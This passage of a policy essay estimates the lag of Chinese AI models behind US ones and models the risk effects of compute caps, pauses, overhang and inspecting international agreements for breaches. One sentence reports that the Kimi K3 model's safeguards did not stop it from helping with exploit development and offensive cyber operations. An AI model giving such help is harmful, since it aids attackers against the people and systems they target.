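Other evidence suggests a longer lag. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks in October 2026. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compares public tests with private ones and estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. However, private testers often run Chinese models through outside services, which may make the models perform worse and the gap look larger.

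A moderate cut in training compute would produce a lag of roughly four to seven months. With the slope that Whitfill and colleagues measured, and time horizons doubling every four months, a lag of this length corresponds to a 5- to 14-fold cut. This doesn't show that export controls caused a cut of that size, because nobody knows how much compute Chinese developers would have had without them.

Smuggling makes it harder to establish how much the rules cut compute. Developers can also rent restricted chips in other countries or keep using chips they bought before the rules changed. If a company has more compute than the rules were meant to allow, a short lag is weak evidence of how well it would do with less.

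Chinese developers under export controls can still train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and use methods that American researchers publish, so their models benefit from compute that the controls don't restrict. A cap on every developer would also slow the leaders, leaving less for others to copy. The lag under export controls may therefore understate how much capability a global cap would remove.

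Distillation may also make the lag larger on some tests than on others. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model outperformed GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but was well behind the leading American models at developing exploits, perhaps because of distillation. Developers may be able to copy much of a stronger model's ordinary performance without matching it on the hardest tasks.

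Changes in the lag over time don't isolate the effect of the controls either. AISI estimated the lag at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026, while export restrictions remained in place. The controls might have had little effect, or the lag might have disappeared without them. The estimates also rely on release dates, so the lag looks shorter when a closed developer keeps its strongest model private.

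Even a reliable estimate of the lag would measure capability, not catastrophic risk. A weaker model without effective safeguards could be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with exploit development or offensive cyber operations.

Gan's scenario gives a rough idea of what restricting the follower's hardware could achieve. Cutting the follower's own research speed by 25 percent, which requires about 44 percent less compute in this model, increases its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. If the leader still pauses for 12 months to do safety research, global risk falls only from 29 to 28 percent. If the leader extends its pause to use the extra time, risk falls to 24 percent, a reduction of about 17 percent. Halving the rate of diffusion lowers risk further, to 18 percent with a longer pause,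 because the follower gets most of its early progress from the leader. These figures leave out the cost and difficulty of either policy.

### When a limit ends

A temporary limit can create an overhang, in which developers have enough hardware to train much larger models as soon as the rules allow. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an analysis from the GPT-4 period, argues that an overhang leads to unusually rapid progress only if the limit ends or fails suddenly and developers can catch up to where they would have been without it.

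Suppose a government freezes the size of the largest permitted training run for two years while developers keep buying chips at the usual rate. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so developers could increase their training runs 25-fold when the freeze ends. On Whitfill and colleagues' slope, that would make time horizons about 4.3 times as long, not counting any improvement in methods during the freeze.

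Whether developers could use all that compute well is less certain. AI Impacts considers two simple possibilities. In one, a developer that stops can later jump back to an underlying curve of progress. In the other, it resumes progress at its old rate and never recovers the lost time. The truth is probably in between, because a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the developer had already done one of 10^27 FLOP. Capped developers would also miss out on the revenue, investment, skilled staff, user data and AI research assistance that stronger models would have brought.

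If developers can catch up quickly, they may move quickly through the most dangerous levels of capability, when more time would be most useful. Researchers would have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of the dangers, but fewer months to act on what they learned. Governments and independent auditors would also have less time to prepare.

AI Impacts nevertheless thinks people go too far in rejecting a slowdown because of overhang. If a limit lasts and developers can't evade it, there is no sudden catch-up. Making compute more expensive or slowing the spread of ideas doesn't leave the same unused capacity. A cap on hardware would leave less overhang than a cap on training runs, since companies would have to obtain chips and build data centres before they could scale up training.

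How a limit ends can therefore matter as much as how strict it is. A law might expire on a fixed date, a court might overturn it, or a government might repeal it because it is alarmed by a rival's progress. Raising the limit gradually would avoid a sudden jump in compute. For example, if the ceiling rose tenfold a year after the two-year freeze, it would take about 4.6 years to catch up with a trend of fivefold annual growth.

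In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan finds that a fast catch-up can lower risk. Suppose safety research achieves nothing, and a lab pauses for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period while its compute keeps growing. The existing model is still fairly weak, so using it for another year adds only 0.028 to cumulative hazard. The lab afterward passes through each later stage faster than it would have without the pause, which removes 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 percent.

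A pause that begins later keeps a more dangerous model in use for the extra year. If the pause begins after about month 12.8, waiting adds more hazard than the faster catch-up removes, so the pause raises risk.

These results assume that step hazard is proportional to speed, so a faster catch-up doesn't make each advance more dangerous. When the lab resumes after the early pause, it advances twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without a pause, and is still 35 percent faster at the end. If monthly step hazard instead rose with the square of speed and full-speed risk were still 75 percent, the same pause would raise the probability of catastrophe to about 78 percent, according to a new calculation from Gan's equations.

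The benefit of a pause depends much more on what researchers learn during it. If the lab moves its capability-research compute to safety work for a year starting at month 1.5, and that work is as productive as Gan's baseline assumes, the probability falls to 20 percent.

### The time to answer a secret breach

A pause by both countries avoids giving a rival time to catch up openly. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a 12-month mutual pause with continuing safety research lowers global risk from 80 to 27 percent, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7 percent. But if the danger continues until both countries finish, the risk with a 24-month pause is 79 percent. All these figures assume that both countries comply.

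If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader has to discover the breach and respond before the follower catches up. The leader would have 12 months to do so at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year of compliance, and 5.74 months after two. The time shrinks because a secret programme launched later would start with more compute, while the capability gap between the countries stays the same.

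An inspection system that works at first can therefore become too slow. If inspectors take ten months to discover a breach, the leader can respond in time at the start of the pause but not a year later. In Gan's model, the time available to respond shrinks only because the follower's research capacity grows. Freezing hardware as well as capability research would keep it at 12 months.

Verification makes timely discovery of a breach more likely, but it doesn't give the leader more time. To deter a breach at the start, inspections need a 32 percent chance of discovering it within the 12 months. After two years, they need the same chance of discovering it within 5.74 months, which takes about twice as much monitoring. After 18.9 months in Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating.

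Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost prevents any agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research, and inspectors can verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5 at the original monitoring cost. Cooperation ends at month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its programme, or if compute doubles every three months instead of six.

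These dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, including how much each country gains from controlling advanced AI. The model also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable. A leader that waited through the full 36-month pause would still finish first after restarting, even if the follower had overtaken it during the pause. Countries that care only about finishing first would therefore have less reason to fear a breach by this follower.

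Inspections with a 32 percent chance of timely discovery may deter breaches, but they would miss a determined cheater 68 percent of the time. A cap's expected effect on risk has to include the chance that it fails. Suppose a tenfold cut in compute would lower risk in proportion, from 10 to 1 percent, if the cap held, but the cap has a 20 percent chance of collapsing, which would bring back the full risk. The expected risk is then 2.8 percent, so the cap removes 72 percent of the risk instead of 90 percent.
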